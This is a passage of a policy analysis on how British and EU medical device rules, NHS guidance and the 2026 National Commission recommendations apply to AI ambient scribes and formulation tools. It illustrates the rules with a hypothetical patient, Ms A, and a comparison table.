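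Doctors' groups objected to the new position. The Royal College of Physicians argues that it leaves responsibility with individual clinicians and trusts (the organisations that run NHS hospitals) instead of sharing it through device regulation. The college also points out that similar tools could face different rules depending on how companies market them. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports the complaint that doctors will have to judge the accuracy of products they aren't trained to assess.

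The MHRA reasons that documenting a conversation has no medical purpose of its own, however useful the document is to clinicians. This is a coherent reading of a definition based on intended purpose, but it fits poorly with how people use summaries. The next clinician may decide what to ask Ms A after reading only the summary, so a missing sentence can affect her care as much as a wrong suggestion.

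The critics may still overestimate what they have lost. In Britain, software devices are class I unless they allow what the rules call direct diagnosis or monitor vital bodily processes. Makers declare class I status themselves. Keeping scribes in class I would have required makers to monitor their products after sale, but no outside body would have had to measure how often the summaries omitted something.

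### What the NHS expects of reviewers

For scribes outside device law, the duty to check comes mainly from the NHS and from professional standards. *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter from NHS England and the MHRA sent to NHS leaders on the day of the new guidance, says users remain responsible for reviewing, validating and approving AI output before anyone relies on it for patient care.

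Under the letter, boards should also make sure that staff receive training in the tools' limits, that someone is clearly accountable for reviewing output, and that the organisation considers the risk of automation bias. Their contracts should let them audit the supplier and respond when it updates the AI model. Boards should check whether a new feature has turned an unregulated product into a device.

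NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* sets an earlier deadline in its advice for patients, which says staff must check notes and letters for accuracy before adding anything to the record. This rule is safer because another clinician may rely on a draft in Ms A's record before anyone has reviewed it.

A board could formally comply with the letter and still give Ms A's supervisor only three minutes per note, because the letter sets no minimum review time and does not require the reviewer to have heard the patient or opened the transcript.

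More evidence may come from the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which examines safety risks across the NHS in England. In *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), its interim chief executive said HSSIB had begun investigating ambient voice technology in hospitals, where the safety implications are "not fully understood".

### The National Commission's plan

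The MHRA set up the independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on future rules. The commission (2026) gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) says the public broadly supported AI in health care, on conditions that included meaningful human oversight and being told when it is used.

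Several recommendations would change the reviewer's position. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports a recommendation that contracts between makers and health care providers state which risk controls each side will maintain, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". Providers would get a toolkit to judge whether they are ready to use a product, and patients would have a route to redress if their care fell below a reasonable standard. HSSIB welcomed a further recommendation that the MHRA advise manufacturers on human factors, the study of how people work with equipment.

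The commission also wants new AI models to start under close supervision and to receive fuller authorisation based on their performance in real use. Monitoring would continue throughout a product's life. The MHRA would gain stronger enforcement powers, and the public could look up safety information about particular devices.

Most of these measures concern medical devices, so they might not apply to a scribe that only summarises. Two other recommendations, to update the definition of a medical device and to address the weaknesses of self-declared class I status, could matter more for Ms A's summary. The commission says that self-declared status leaves regulators with a limited understanding of products' risks and benefits.

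The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Acceptance does not by itself change the law, so for now the July guidance determines which scribes are medical devices.

### Ms A's drafts under both systems

The table shows how the two systems would probably treat four products that Ms A's clinic might buy.

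| Product | EU | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Interview summary, sold for documentation | Probably not a device | Not a device |
| The same summary, advertised as guiding diagnosis | Device, at least class IIa, high-risk | Device, probably class IIa |
| Formulation, with no diagnosis or plan | Probably a device, at least class IIa, high-risk | Probably a device, class uncertain |
| Formulation with a suggested diagnosis and treatment plan | Device, at least class IIa, high-risk | Device, probably class IIa |

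The third product is the hardest to classify. None of the MHRA's examples is a formulation, but the products it leaves unregulated do not "derive or recommend any new information" to influence clinical decisions. A claim about what maintains Ms A's low mood is new information meant to guide her treatment.

The British class would then depend on whether the tool supplies decisive information for a diagnosis, or its maker claims that it supports diagnostic work. If neither is true, it could be class I. In the EU, supplying information for treatment decisions is enough to put a tool in class IIa. A company might therefore certify its own formulation tool for sale in Leeds but need an outside assessment to sell it in Belfast.

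The legal status of the sentence about perfectionism could also depend on which product wrote it. The maker of a formulation tool intends this kind of output, so device law would apply. A summary tool might add the sentence by mistake, but the MHRA says that unintended output does not in itself give a product a new purpose. The tool could therefore remain unregulated, though its maker should design it to prevent such additions.

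The missing remark about Ms A's partner is the bigger gap. If a summary tool left it out, probably neither EU nor British device law would apply, and the interviewing clinician would have to notice the omission. A high-risk formulation tool that worked from the summary would lack the remark too. From August 2028, the EU duty to supply relevant input would give the clinic a legal reason to give the formulation tool the full interview instead. A British clinic can already choose to do the same.
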